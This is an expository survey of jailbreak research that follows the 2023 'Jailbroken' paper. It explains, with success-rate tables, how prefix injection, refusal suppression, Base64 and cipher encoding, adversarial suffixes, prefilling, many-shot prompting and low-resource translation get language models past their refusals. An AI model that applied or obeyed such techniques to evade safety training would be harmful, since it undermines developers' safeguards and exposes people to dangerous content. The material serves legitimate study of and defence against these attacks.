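# The influence of the "Jailbroken" paper (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) on later jailbreak research

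## The 2023 paper and its two explanations of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. People began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT soon after OpenAI released it in late 2022, first on social media and later on a dedicated site. Many were role-play scripts that users had found by trial and error, with little explanation of why they worked.

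In July 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, published *Jailbroken*, which traced jailbreaks to two failures of safety training that they named competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Wei is the first author, and Haghtalab and Steinhardt are credited equally as advisers, so the framework is joint work, though later papers tend to cite it as "Wei et al." The three researchers presented it as a talk at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference.

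### How a chatbot learns to refuse

Developers train a chatbot of this kind in several stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. This model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse requests. Instruction tuning then teaches it to do what a user asks, and safety training teaches it to refuse some of those requests. In practice, the last two stages overlap, and developers often use the same tools for both.

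*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described those tools for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned the pretrained network to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the first network so that its answers scored well with the reward model. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

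OpenAI used the same methods for GPT-4 and put more weight on refusals. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), contractors rewarded refusals of certain kinds of request, and a classifier using a written rubric gave extra reward for refusing in the right style. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content. It also acknowledged that this training did not fully prevent jailbreaks, and that the pretrained model's abilities "remain latent" after fine-tuning.

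In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected crowdworkers' judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness in separate datasets, then trained on both. The method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful and then trains it to be harmless.

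### Competing objectives

Competing objectives is the failure in which a prompt makes a model's language-modelling or instruction-following training conflict with its safety training. On most prompts, these objectives are compatible. An attacker looks for a prompt to which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation and would also break the user's instructions.

In the paper's mildest example, a user asks which tools would cut down a stop sign, and GPT-4 refuses. In prefix injection, the attacker adds an instruction to begin the answer with words that rarely precede a refusal, such as an eager agreement. Wei and colleagues explain the effect in two steps. First, the model writes the opening because the instruction looks harmless by itself and training penalises a model for ignoring harmless instructions. Second, the model has to continue from that opening, and since a refusal would be unusual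 there in ordinary writing, the most likely continuation is a list of tools.

In refusal suppression, the prompt instructs the model to avoid the usual words and forms of a refusal, such as apologies and disclaimers. Following this instruction makes the model less likely to begin its answer in a way that leads to a refusal. Once the answer has started differently, the model's training on ordinary text makes an abrupt reversal unlikely. Wei and colleagues interpret the popular role-play scripts similarly, as detailed instructions combined with a set opening.

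Bai and colleagues had used the phrase "competing objectives" a year earlier for the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, which they had also measured. They found that a preference model (another name for a reward model) that had learned mainly to judge one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other. Wei and colleagues widened the idea to include language modelling, the tendency to continue with a plausible next word. Later writers often narrow it again. Both *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) present competing objectives as a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness or safety. That version fits a harmful request disguised as an educational one, but it fits prefix injection less well, because the second step of that attack depends on the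 words already in the answer and has little to do with helpfulness.

### Mismatched generalization

Mismatched generalization is the failure in which a model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training does not cover. Pretraining uses much more text than safety training, and the text is more varied, so a model can pick up abilities that nobody had in mind when collecting examples of requests to refuse.

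The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model can learn to read Base64 from its pretraining data. If the stop-sign question is encoded this way, the model can decode it, and its training to follow instructions carries over to the decoded text. Its training to refuse may not carry over, because the safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests in Base64. GPT-4 gave a detailed answer to the encoded question. The same explanation applies to simple ciphers, altered spellings, sensitive words split into pieces and unusual output formats.

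The developers' published descriptions of their training fit this account. More than 96% of the InstructGPT dataset was English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, so instruction following spreads well beyond its training examples. OpenAI wrote that it had designed and tested GPT-4's safety measures mostly in English and had not robustly tested them in other languages. Neither document shows that refusals spread less far than instruction following. To show that, the Berkeley group had to look at how the models behaved under attack.

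### The experiment

In late April and early May 2023, the researchers tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. One was a control that sent the request unchanged. The others included simple attacks based on the two explanations, combinations of these attacks, attacks in which a model helped disguise the request, and four popular scripts from the sharing site. Some were ablations, versions of an attack weakened to test whether a particular ingredient mattered.

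The requests came in two sets. The curated set had 32 requests, including all 16 harmful examples from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 and 16 that the group adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data (red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults). For the second set, GPT-4 generated 500 candidates. The group removed near-duplicates and any requests that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 would answer without a jailbreak, which left 317. They did not look at this set until they had collected the results, so they could not have fitted the attacks to it.

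The authors labelled about 5,500 responses by hand, since many were in code or garbled. They marked a response "good bot" if the model declined to give the harmful content, "bad bot" if the response was harmful and on topic, and "unclear" otherwise, for example when the model misread an encoded request. The attack success rate is the share of "bad bot" responses. Later researchers reused the attacks and the labels.

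| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Same, with a neutral opening | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Same, with the rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64, for request and answer | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Most successful public role-play script | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Five-part combination | 94% | 81% | 3% |
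| Adaptive attacker | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Attack success rates on the 32 curated requests.*

The best single method on GPT-4, which combined prefix injection, refusal suppression, Base64, a style restriction and a request for website content, succeeded on 30 of the 32 curated requests. On Claude v1.3, a four-part combination did slightly better than this method, at 84%. An adaptive attacker, who can try several attacks on a request and succeeds if any one works, got an answer to every curated request from all three models. This attacker could try 28 different attacks on each request. The held-out set was a stricter test because the group ran only its three strongest attacks on it. An adaptive attacker with those three still succeeded on 96% of the requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude v1.3.

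The ablations matter most for the theory. Prefix injection, which asks the model to begin with an agreement, succeeded on 22% of requests to GPT-4, but asking for a neutral greeting instead succeeded on only 6%. If any added instruction could distract a model from refusing, the two should have worked about equally well. Inverting the rules of refusal suppression, so that the prompt invited apologies and disclaimers, lowered its success rate from 25% to 0%. The counts are small (seven successes against two, and eight against none), but GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. Prefix injection failed completely on Claude v1.3, so the comparison is uninformative for that model.

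The results of the Base64 ablations are less clear. On GPT-4, the attack succeeded 34% of the time when both the request and the answer were in Base64, but only 9% when the answer could be in plain text. In one response printed in the paper, GPT-4 wrote out the decoded request in English and then refused it. Safety training may well apply to an encoded request once the model has decoded it into ordinary words. If so, the gap in coverage is narrower than a complete inability to refuse Base64 requests.

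Three of the four public role-play scripts never succeeded against Claude v1.3, and the fourth succeeded 9% of the time. Anthropic appears to have trained the model specifically to resist harmful role play, perhaps too strongly, since under two of the scripts it failed even a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn". Other attacks still worked, and Wei and colleagues concluded that training against known attacks is not enough.

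### Why the authors expected scale not to help

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data will not by themselves remove either failure. In the case of competing objectives they put the likely root cause in the quantity that training maximises, and they pointed to the RLHF objective of InstructGPT. In simplified notation, Ouyang and colleagues had the training maximise:

$$
J = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right] \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\log \pi_{\text{new}}(z)]
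$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's answer, *z* is a passage of pretraining text, π<sub>new</sub> is the model in training, and 𝔼 is an average. The term *r* is the reward model's score for the answer, and it reflects any preference the raters have for refusing harmful requests.

The next term penalizes the model for moving away from π<sub>old</sub>, the earlier version trained to imitate the contractors' answers. It uses the log ratio of the probabilities that the two versions give to the same answer. The average of this log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty, weighted by β, is meant to keep the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. The last term, weighted by γ, rewards the model for giving high probability to ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added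 it because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

So only one term can favour refusal, and it can conflict with the other two, which keep the model close to what it was before. Suppose the earlier model would refuse a certain prompt half the time. A new model that always refuses it incurs a KL penalty of at least β × ln 2, or about 0.7β. If the earlier model would refuse only once in a thousand times, because the prompt makes refusal an improbable continuation, the penalty is at least β × ln 1000, or about 6.9β. The penalty for refusing is therefore largest on the prompts that a jailbreaker would look for. With InstructGPT, the reward also favoured compliance, since OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first when a user asked for something potentially harmful.

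The argument is weaker as an explanation of the models in the experiment. Wei and colleagues describe the KL term as a distance from the base model, whereas Ouyang and colleagues measure it from the fine-tuned one. This difference hardly weakens the argument, because the fine-tuned model had learned to follow instructions and the penalty preserves that behavior too. For GPT-4, OpenAI cited the InstructGPT methods but did not give the objective or its weights. Anthropic's published method is a bigger problem for the argument, because Bai and colleagues set the KL weight at 0.001, thought the penalty might be entirely unnecessary, and mixed in no pretraining text. At that weight, the larger penalty in the example above is only about 0.007. If Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 in a similar way, the KL and pretraining terms cannot be the reason it was vulnerable to the same attacks as GPT-4.

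The argument still holds in a looser form, which is that safety training only partly changes a model that pretraining has already shaped, whatever the exact formula. Wei and colleagues suggest moving beyond pretraining first and fine-tuning afterwards, for instance by bringing human values into pretraining itself. This remedy fits the looser version of the argument at least as well as the stricter one.

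The evidence for mismatched generalization was more direct. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests in Base64, giving an "unclear" response to 91% of them and a harmful one to 3%. GPT-4 could follow them, and gave a harmful answer to 34%. It had gained an ability without matching safeguards, and Wei and colleagues expected this to happen again as models gained more abilities. But the two commercial models differ in more than size, and some attacks worked less well on GPT-4. The most successful public role-play script had a success rate of 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4.

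The authors therefore proposed safety-capability parity, the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter built on a weaker model that cannot read Base64 would let through both the encoded request and the encoded answer, and human raters would struggle with them too. Capable models can also help the attacker. When the group asked Claude v1.3 to disguise a request, it sometimes used Base64 without any hint to do so. However, the group did not test any filters, leaving that to the builders of defences. The paper is also inconsistent about how firmly it makes the claim, saying in one place that parity "may be necessary" and in another that it is needed.

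### Limits of the evidence

Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic of their findings before publication, but they tested the models through the companies' ordinary interfaces, without access to weights or training data. They acknowledge that this allowed only indirect confirmation of their hypotheses. Attacks designed from the two ideas worked, and the ablations mostly came out as predicted, but the researchers could not observe the conflict inside a model or check that the safety data lacked Base64. The strongest attacks also mixed both kinds of failure, so nobody can tell how much of the 94% is due to each. The paper called for open replications of safety-trained models, and left open whether researchers could explain the results of safety training from a model's internal workings, find jailbreaks automatically, or do more damage over several turns of conversation.

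An answer labelled "bad bot" had to be harmful and on topic, but the authors did not score its quality. The success rates therefore show how often the models complied, but not how useful the answers would have been to someone with bad intentions. Outsiders can no longer check this with Claude v1.3, because Anthropic scheduled the Claude 1 models for retirement on 6 November 2024, according to its *model deprecations* page.

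## Competing objectives in suffix attacks, many-shot attacks and accounts of refusal

### Adversarial suffixes

People had to write the attacks in *Jailbroken* by hand. Later in July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced a program that automates this work by searching for an adversarial suffix. The suffix is a string of about 20 tokens, usually meaningless to a reader, that makes a model comply when an attacker adds it to a harmful request.

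Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that make the model open its answer by agreeing to the request and repeating it. They did not target one particular harmful text because a request has many possible answers, and a suffix tuned to one of them would not carry over to other requests. They credited the idea of targeting the opening to Wei and colleagues and to Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, whose *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* had appeared shortly before *Jailbroken*. Carlini's group, attacking models that accept images, had often needed to target only the first token. With text alone this is risky, since a suffix could get an agreeable first word by changing the subject. Repeating the request in the target keeps the answer on topic.

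If *x* is the request, *s* the suffix and *y*\* the target opening, which is *H* tokens long, the program tries to minimize this loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^{*}\mid x,s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(y^{*}_i\mid x,s,y^{*}_1,\dots,y^{*}_{i-1})
$$

The loss is zero if the model is certain to begin with the target, and it grows as that opening becomes less likely. The loss covers only this opening, not the harmful content meant to follow. The attack relies on the model to continue from the opening, which is the second half of Wei and colleagues' explanation of prefix injection.

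The program swaps whole tokens because text, unlike the pixels of an image, cannot change by tiny amounts. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which swaps would lower the loss, tests a random sample of the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. Computing the gradients requires the model's weights. To find a suffix that works widely, the program adds up the losses for many requests and several models.

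On Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, the search found a working suffix for 99 of 100 harmful requests. A single suffix trained on 25 requests worked on 98% of new ones, and the corresponding figure for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat was 84%. Suffixes trained on open models also worked on commercial models whose weights Zou and colleagues could not see. Their summary gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude, but their detailed figures vary more.

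| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Written instruction to begin with an agreement | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes trained on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

*Attack success rates on 388 requests, counting any reasonable attempt to do what the request asked.*

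The last row describes an adaptive attacker. The 2.1% applies only to Claude 2, and attacks on the older Claude model succeeded almost half the time. The second row is a simple form of prefix injection, which Zou and colleagues took from *Jailbroken* as a baseline. It raised the success rate on the GPT models by only about four or five percentage points.

The suffix attack borrowed its target, and most of its gain came from its search method. Two older search methods never succeeded on more than 11% of requests to either open model. AutoPrompt, the closest predecessor, did nearly as well as the new method on Vicuna, but on Llama-2 its shared suffix worked on only 35% of new requests, compared with 84% for the new method. The two methods differ only slightly. AutoPrompt picks one position in the string and tries replacements there, while the new method considers every position at each step.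 Reliable transfer to models not used in the search was also new. Transfer may have worked best on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

### Whether suffixes fit either failure

The second step of that explanation applies to suffix attacks. The first, in which the model agrees because the user told it to, does not apply because an unreadable string contains no evident instruction to agree.

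*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Carlos Peláez-González and colleagues) therefore puts suffixes under a third failure, lack of robustness, meaning that safety training has too few examples in some areas of harmful content for refusals to survive small changes to the input. The argument for this category is that suffix attacks resemble attacks on computer vision, where changes to an image too small for a person to see can flip a classifier's answer. In a suffix attack, the request stays in plain English and the model would normally refuse it, but adding a string that means nothing to a person makes the model comply. Zou and colleagues drew the same comparison, and warned that developers of vision systems almost never use the best defences because these defences are slow, reduce accuracy and stop only narrow kinds of attack.

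Lack of robustness is close to mismatched generalization, as both attribute jailbreaks to limited coverage in safety training. But Base64 is a whole kind of input that safety training missed, whereas a suffix is attached to a request that the training did cover. Unfamiliarity alone is also a poor explanation of why suffixes work, because weaker search methods produced strings with no regard for meaning too, and those strings seldom worked.

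The argument that suffix attacks exploit competing objectives is that their loss rewards only an agreeable opening. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) cites Wei and colleagues and Zou and colleagues together for prefix injection. A 2025 paper on detecting jailbreaks also groups optimized attacks under competing objectives, while NIST, the US standards agency, lists them separately from both competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

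Each label seems to explain half of the attack. Lack of robustness explains how a meaningless string can make the model likely to agree, and competing objectives explains why agreeing is enough to make it give the rest of the answer.

### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave a more specific account of why the opening matters so much. They argue that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer, a condition they call shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

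$$
p(h\mid x) = p(h_1\mid x)\times p(h_2,h_3,\dots\mid x,h_1)
$$

Safety training can make a harmful response very unlikely just by lowering the probability that the model starts with a compliant token. The model then looks safe, but once something gets it past the first token, the probability that it continues with harmful content may be as high as it was before safety training.

Their first piece of evidence concerns refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The base model had no safety training, but when the researchers started its answers with a short apology and refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training has a shortcut, which is to change only the first words of an answer.

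They then measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models at each token of harmful answers, and found that it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Finally, they tested prefilling, which means writing the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting the safety-trained model continue. This succeeded 42.1% of the time with five prefilled tokens and 57.0% with forty.

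Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to how models are trained. People who write example answers do not start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

Their fix was to add the missing examples. They trained the model to refuse 256 harmful requests, half the time after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in harmless requests to preserve its usefulness, and its score on a general test fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

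| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, same requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, Zou and colleagues' requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, same requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

*Attack success rates before and after the extra training, as judged by GPT-4.*

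In the suffix rows, the model recovered less often than it did from prefilled openings, where it recovered almost every time. If a suffix did nothing except produce an agreeable opening, the two rates should be about the same. The difference suggests that the suffix continues to influence the answer after the opening, which gives some support for treating robustness as a separate problem.

The June 2024 version of the paper does not cite *Jailbroken*, so any influence came indirectly, through attacks such as Zou and colleagues'. It refines the second step of the 2023 explanation by locating the weakness at particular positions in the answer and measuring it inside open models, which Wei and colleagues could not do with commercial ones. It also covers cases with no competing instruction. Changing a model's sampling settings can be enough to avoid the usual refusal, and fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat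 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The paper is less useful for explaining Base64 attacks, where the model may not recognize that it should refuse.

The fix also qualifies the 2023 claim that the conflict comes from the training objective and that more data will not remove it. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred unusual examples removed most of the weakness to prefilling, so the weakness seems to come at least partly from a gap in what safety training covered. Peláez-González and colleagues classify prefilled openings as mismatched generalization, because safety training may cover the request but not an answer that has already begun to comply. However, the evidence for the fix comes from one small model, and Qi and colleagues expect that attackers may adapt to it.

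### Unfinished sentences and conflicting instructions

Kim and colleagues studied a related conflict in newer open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. They turned 210 harmful questions into unfinished sentences, each ending with a few words that invite the model to complete it. Every model gave harmful answers more often to the unfinished versions than to the complete ones. When a model refused, it tended to do so after finishing the sentence, and an instruction not to end the sentence delayed the refusal further. An attack counted as a success if the judging model gave the response any harm score above zero. Newer models were better at resisting both the complete and the unfinished versions.

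This conflict between continuing the text coherently and refusing is close to competing objectives as Wei and colleagues first described it. The finding also suggests that the depth of a refusal depends on grammar as well as on the number of tokens. However, of the nine kinds of unfinished ending that the researchers tried, those that framed the request as hypothetical or seemed to correct it made the models safer than the complete question did.

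Kim and colleagues also trained a Llama model to break off and refuse in mid-sentence. The training helped against one kind of ending in the training set but did little against the others in the set, and most endings outside it became slightly more effective. The same training made a Qwen model produce more harmful text. Kim and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to abrupt refusal conflicting with the coherence that a model learns in pretraining. Qi and colleagues had trained for equally abrupt refusals with much better results, perhaps because their examples broke off at random points instead of after a few set phrases.

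Adjusting individual neurons gave finer control. Doubling the activity of neurons associated with the end of a sentence led to more immediate refusals, but quadrupling it produced irrelevant text.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, studied how a model internally handles a simpler conflict, and cited the hypothesis in *Jailbroken* as a reason to study such conflicts. They told Llama-2 chat models to complete a factual statement truthfully in one word, but forbade them to use a certain word. When the forbidden word was the right answer, the two instructions conflicted, and the odds of the right answer were on average more than a thousand times lower than when the forbidden word was a wrong answer.

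To find out which parts of the network caused this, they split the 7B model into 1,057 components. They took each component's output from a prompt with competing objectives, inserted it into a matching prompt without them, and measured how far the odds of the right answer fell. The top 35 components together suppressed the answer as strongly as the whole set. For the 13B and 70B models, it took 36 and 34 components. The most important attention heads, which move information between words, attended to the forbidden word far more than other heads. But they worked in varied ways, and the researchers could not fully explain even one.

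Some of the components followed crude rules. When an irrelevant word was forbidden, the 7B model gave California as the location of the Golden Gate Bridge with 96.3% probability. When the researchers also described the assistant as being "from California", the probability dropped to 17.7%, because the suppressing components reacted to the wrong word. This shows that a model can resolve a conflict between instructions through a loose collection of heuristics, which an unrelated word can trigger. It cannot confirm the 2023 account of jailbreaks, because the task involves no harmful request or refusal.

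### Many-shot jailbreaking

Another attack, many-shot jailbreaking, overcomes refusal by filling a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The attacker puts the real request at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) tested the attack with up to 256 dialogues. On Claude 2.0, requests for deceptive content succeeded 0.4% of the time with one dialogue, 37% with 64 and 73% with 205. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 31% of the time against the same model with 128 dialogues, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack in the benchmark.

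Zeming Wei and colleagues had already studied a short version of the many-shot attack in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023). Anil and colleagues cite both this paper and Alexander Wei's *Jailbroken* as "Wei et al.", and in one place they mistakenly credit the competing-objectives attack to Zeming Wei's paper.

Their main finding is that the attack strengthens at a predictable rate. With *n* dialogues in the prompt,

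$$
-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n)] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K
$$

The left side is the average negative log probability of a harmful answer, so a lower value means a more effective attack. *C* sets the curve's starting height, which the researchers call the intercept. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls as the attacker adds dialogues, and *K* is the level it approaches. If *K* is zero, the attacker needs (*C*/*L*)<sup>1/α</sup> dialogues to bring the left side down to a level *L*. With an α of 0.5, doubling *C* quadruples that number.

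Ordinary safety training had this effect. It raised *C*, making a harmful answer less likely at the start, but did not reduce α. (One caption in the paper describes the change in *C* as a decrease, contrary to the main text.) Training aimed at the attack also left α almost unchanged. The researchers trained models to give harmless answers to prompts with up to ten dialogues and tested them on prompts with up to about thirty. After such training, the attack needs a longer prompt but can still succeed.

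Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family were more susceptible, as they tended to have a higher α and so needed fewer dialogues. Wei and colleagues had argued that scale would not remove the failures they described, and in this case it made them worse.

Anil and colleagues also combined their attack with one from *Jailbroken*, adding an agreeable opening in the assistant's voice to every dialogue and to the final request. This is closer to prefilling than to the written instruction Wei and colleagues tested. The opening made harmful answers to requests about illegal or regulated goods more likely at every prompt length. Adversarial suffixes combined less well with the attack, helping a great deal when the prompt contained no dialogues but much less when it contained many.

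"Many-shot Jailbreaking" attributes the attack's success to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. As evidence, it reports similar power laws on six question-answering datasets unrelated to harmful requests, measured on Anthropic's base model for Claude 2.0. If the same mechanism drives both results, developers may struggle to block the attack without damaging the model's ability to learn from harmless examples.

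The 2023 framework explains only part of this. Competing objectives broadly fits, because language modelling favours continuing the pattern while safety training favours breaking it, and Peláez-González and colleagues classify the attack this way. But the idea does not predict a power law or explain why larger models should have a steeper one. Mismatched generalization also fits, because context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew very quickly in 2023, and existing safety training worked against short versions of the attack but not long ones. Anil and colleagues also found that relabelling the speakers in the dialogues seemed to strengthen the attack, and suggest that the safety data may not have covered the new labels. But if gaps in coverage were the whole problem, training on the attack should have flattened the curve, and it did not.

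In at least one case, changing the prompt before the model read it worked better than retraining. In an attack on Claude 2.0 with 205 dialogues, warnings before and after the prompt reduced the success rate for deceptive content from 61% to 2%. A defence from Zeming Wei and colleagues, which puts examples of refusals at the front of the prompt, reduced it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues did not establish how much such warnings would harm the model's answers to legitimate long prompts.

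## Mismatched generalization in attacks by language and encoding

Attacks by language or encoding put a request in a form that the model can read but that its safety training probably missed. Unlike adversarial suffixes and many-shot prompts, they do not need to push the model towards complying. Wei and colleagues listed translation among these forms but did not include it among the attacks in their main results.

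### Translating the request

Three months after *Jailbroken*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested translation as an attack on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages, then translated the answers back into English. The requests came from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues had published with their suffix attack. They divided the languages into three groups of four by how much text in each language is available for training models.

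Yong and colleagues borrowed both their explanation and much of their method from *Jailbroken*. They interpreted their result as mismatched generalization, labelled answers by hand in the same three categories under new names, and reused the adaptive attacker, who here may pick any language in a group. They also ran four of the attacks tested in *Jailbroken* for comparison.

| Attack | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
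|---|---|---|---|
| English, unchanged | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Any of the four low-resource languages above | 79.0% | 21.0% | – |
| Any of four mid-resource languages | 21.9% | 78.1% | – |
| Any of four high-resource languages | 11.0% | 89.0% | – |
| Base64 | 0.2% | 99.6% | 0.2% |
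| Prefix injection | 2.5% | 97.3% | 0.2% |
| Refusal suppression | 11.9% | 87.5% | 0.6% |
| Most successful public role-play script from 2023 | 55.8% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

*Results on GPT-4 for 520 AdvBench requests.*

Each group gave the attacker four tries, so the number of attempts cannot explain the gap between 79% and 11%. The Hmong results are the most informative about the theory. GPT-4 handled Hmong badly, often just identifying the language or translating the request into English, but it hardly ever refused. Of the Hmong answers that clearly complied or refused, about 86% complied. Refusal had declined faster than ability, as mismatched generalization predicts, although weak ability also limited what the attack could achieve.

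Yong and colleagues say their paper shows how the attack works but does not explain why. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so the researchers could not tell how the model had learned these languages. They also did not study whether the unclear answers came from poor translations or from GPT-4's poor command of the language.

### What happened to the original attacks

The comparison attacks succeeded much less often in Yong and colleagues' tests than in "Jailbroken". Base64's success rate fell from 34% of requests to one request out of 520, and prefix injection's fell from 22% to 2.5%. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added safeguards against these attacks in the newer GPT-4.

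The two experiments also used different requests, so their figures are not directly comparable. However, the role-play script's success rate fell only from 75% to 56%. If harder requests in AdvBench explained the drop for Base64, the script's rate should have fallen by about as much. Some targeted patching therefore seems likely, but it did not extend to Zulu.

### Ciphers and the ROT13 forecast

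Researchers soon extended the idea to other ways of disguising requests. Youliang Yuan and colleagues held whole conversations with GPT-4 in ciphers, and some ciphers bypassed its refusals almost every time in several areas of harm. Surveys also adopted the category. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) put encodings and translation under mismatched generalization, and added optimized suffixes as a form of obfuscation.

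In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues, including all three *Jailbroken* authors, created the mismatch on purpose. According to *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), they used a fine-tuning service to teach GPT-4 a cipher from harmless examples, then trained it on harmful examples in the cipher and refusals in plain text. The model learned to comply with harmful requests written in the cipher while refusing those in plain text.

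*Jailbroken* also tested ROT13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions written in ROT13, and 62% of its responses were unclear, compared with 91% for Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 might be able to follow them.

Later evidence on whether models can use ROT13 is mixed. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered simple questions correctly in ROT13 when prompted to, whereas Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models could not produce legible ROT13. The three open models in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) could not decode it. These results support the general expectation that some later models would learn the cipher, but they do not settle the forecast about GPT-5,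 which neither paper tested.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that some models can hold an encrypted conversation and still refuse harmful requests in it, so being able to read a cipher does not always make a model vulnerable to attacks that use it.

The 2023 comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Base64 has a rough parallel in the open Qwen2.5 models. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B could not read Base64. The 14B and 32B versions can, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that about a fifth of their answers to 150 Base64 requests passed a low threshold for harmfulness. The two papers used different prompts and measures, but the larger models again gained an ability without safeguards that fully matched it.

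### When a refusal is not evidence of safety

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a high refusal rate can mislead. They replaced ordinary letters with lookalike characters in harmful and harmless requests, then sent the requests to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the harmful requests, which would be an excellent score on a normal jailbreak benchmark, but it also refused 99% of the harmless ones. In plain text it had refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, so under the encoding it no longer distinguished between them. Under the same encoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and only 30% of the harmless ones.

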